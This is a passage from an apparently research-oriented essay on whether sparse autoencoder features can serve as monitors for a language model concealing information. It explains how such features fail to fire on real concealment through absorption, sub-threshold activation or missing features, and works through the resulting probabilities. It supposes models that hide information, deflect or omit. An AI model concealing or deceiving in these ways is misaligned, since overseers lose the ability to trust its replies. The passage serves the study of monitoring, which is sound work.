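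A random dictionary would be a useful baseline for the whole procedure, because if it yields equally convincing "concealment features", finding some in a trained dictionary means little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay near random starting points. These scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on how accurately a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The restriction was fairly loose, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random one can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction the SAE needs to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, editing scores fell to about 0.6. Even then, at one setting, the best single feature identified concepts such as sentiment as accurately as in an ordinary SAE.

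### What a silent feature shows

If a feature is inactive during a verified case of concealment, it does not mark all concealment, and a monitor that relies on it would have missed that case. The model may still have another internal sign of concealment. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

A feature may be inactive because the relevant component is present but below the threshold, like the hundred components of 0.1 in the earlier example. The researcher can check for this by looking at the feature's score before ReLU sets it to zero. Another possible reason is absorption, in which a narrower feature activates in place of a broader one. For instance, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on an algebra problem because a feature for algebra is active instead. Similarly, a general concealment feature might be inactive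 when a feature for hiding a trade is active.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss texts they should detect. They gave a language model examples that activate a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with highly accurate descriptions, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so poor imitations do not explain the misses.

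Most features did well on this test, but concealment features might do worse. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rarely active and those that stopped responding when the text was cut to about 20 tokens. A concealment feature could easily belong to both groups. They also found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, so a bigger SAE may not solve the problem.

The dictionary may also lack the right feature. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Concealment is presumably rare in the text used to train most SAEs, so they may miss its features too. Any of these reasons could explain why the deception features in Secret Agenda were inactive.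 A linear probe that detects the lie from the same activations would show that they contain information about it.

The more often a feature detects real concealment, the more its inactivity suggests that a reply is candid. Suppose that 10% of replies conceal something and that the feature is active on 5% of candid replies. If it is also active on 90% of concealing replies, finding it inactive lowers the probability of concealment from 10% to about 1%. If it detects half of them, the probability falls only to 5.5%, and if it detects a fifth, to 8.6%. A detection rate measured on deflection may not hold for omission, so an inactive feature may be good evidence against one strategy and almost no evidence against another.
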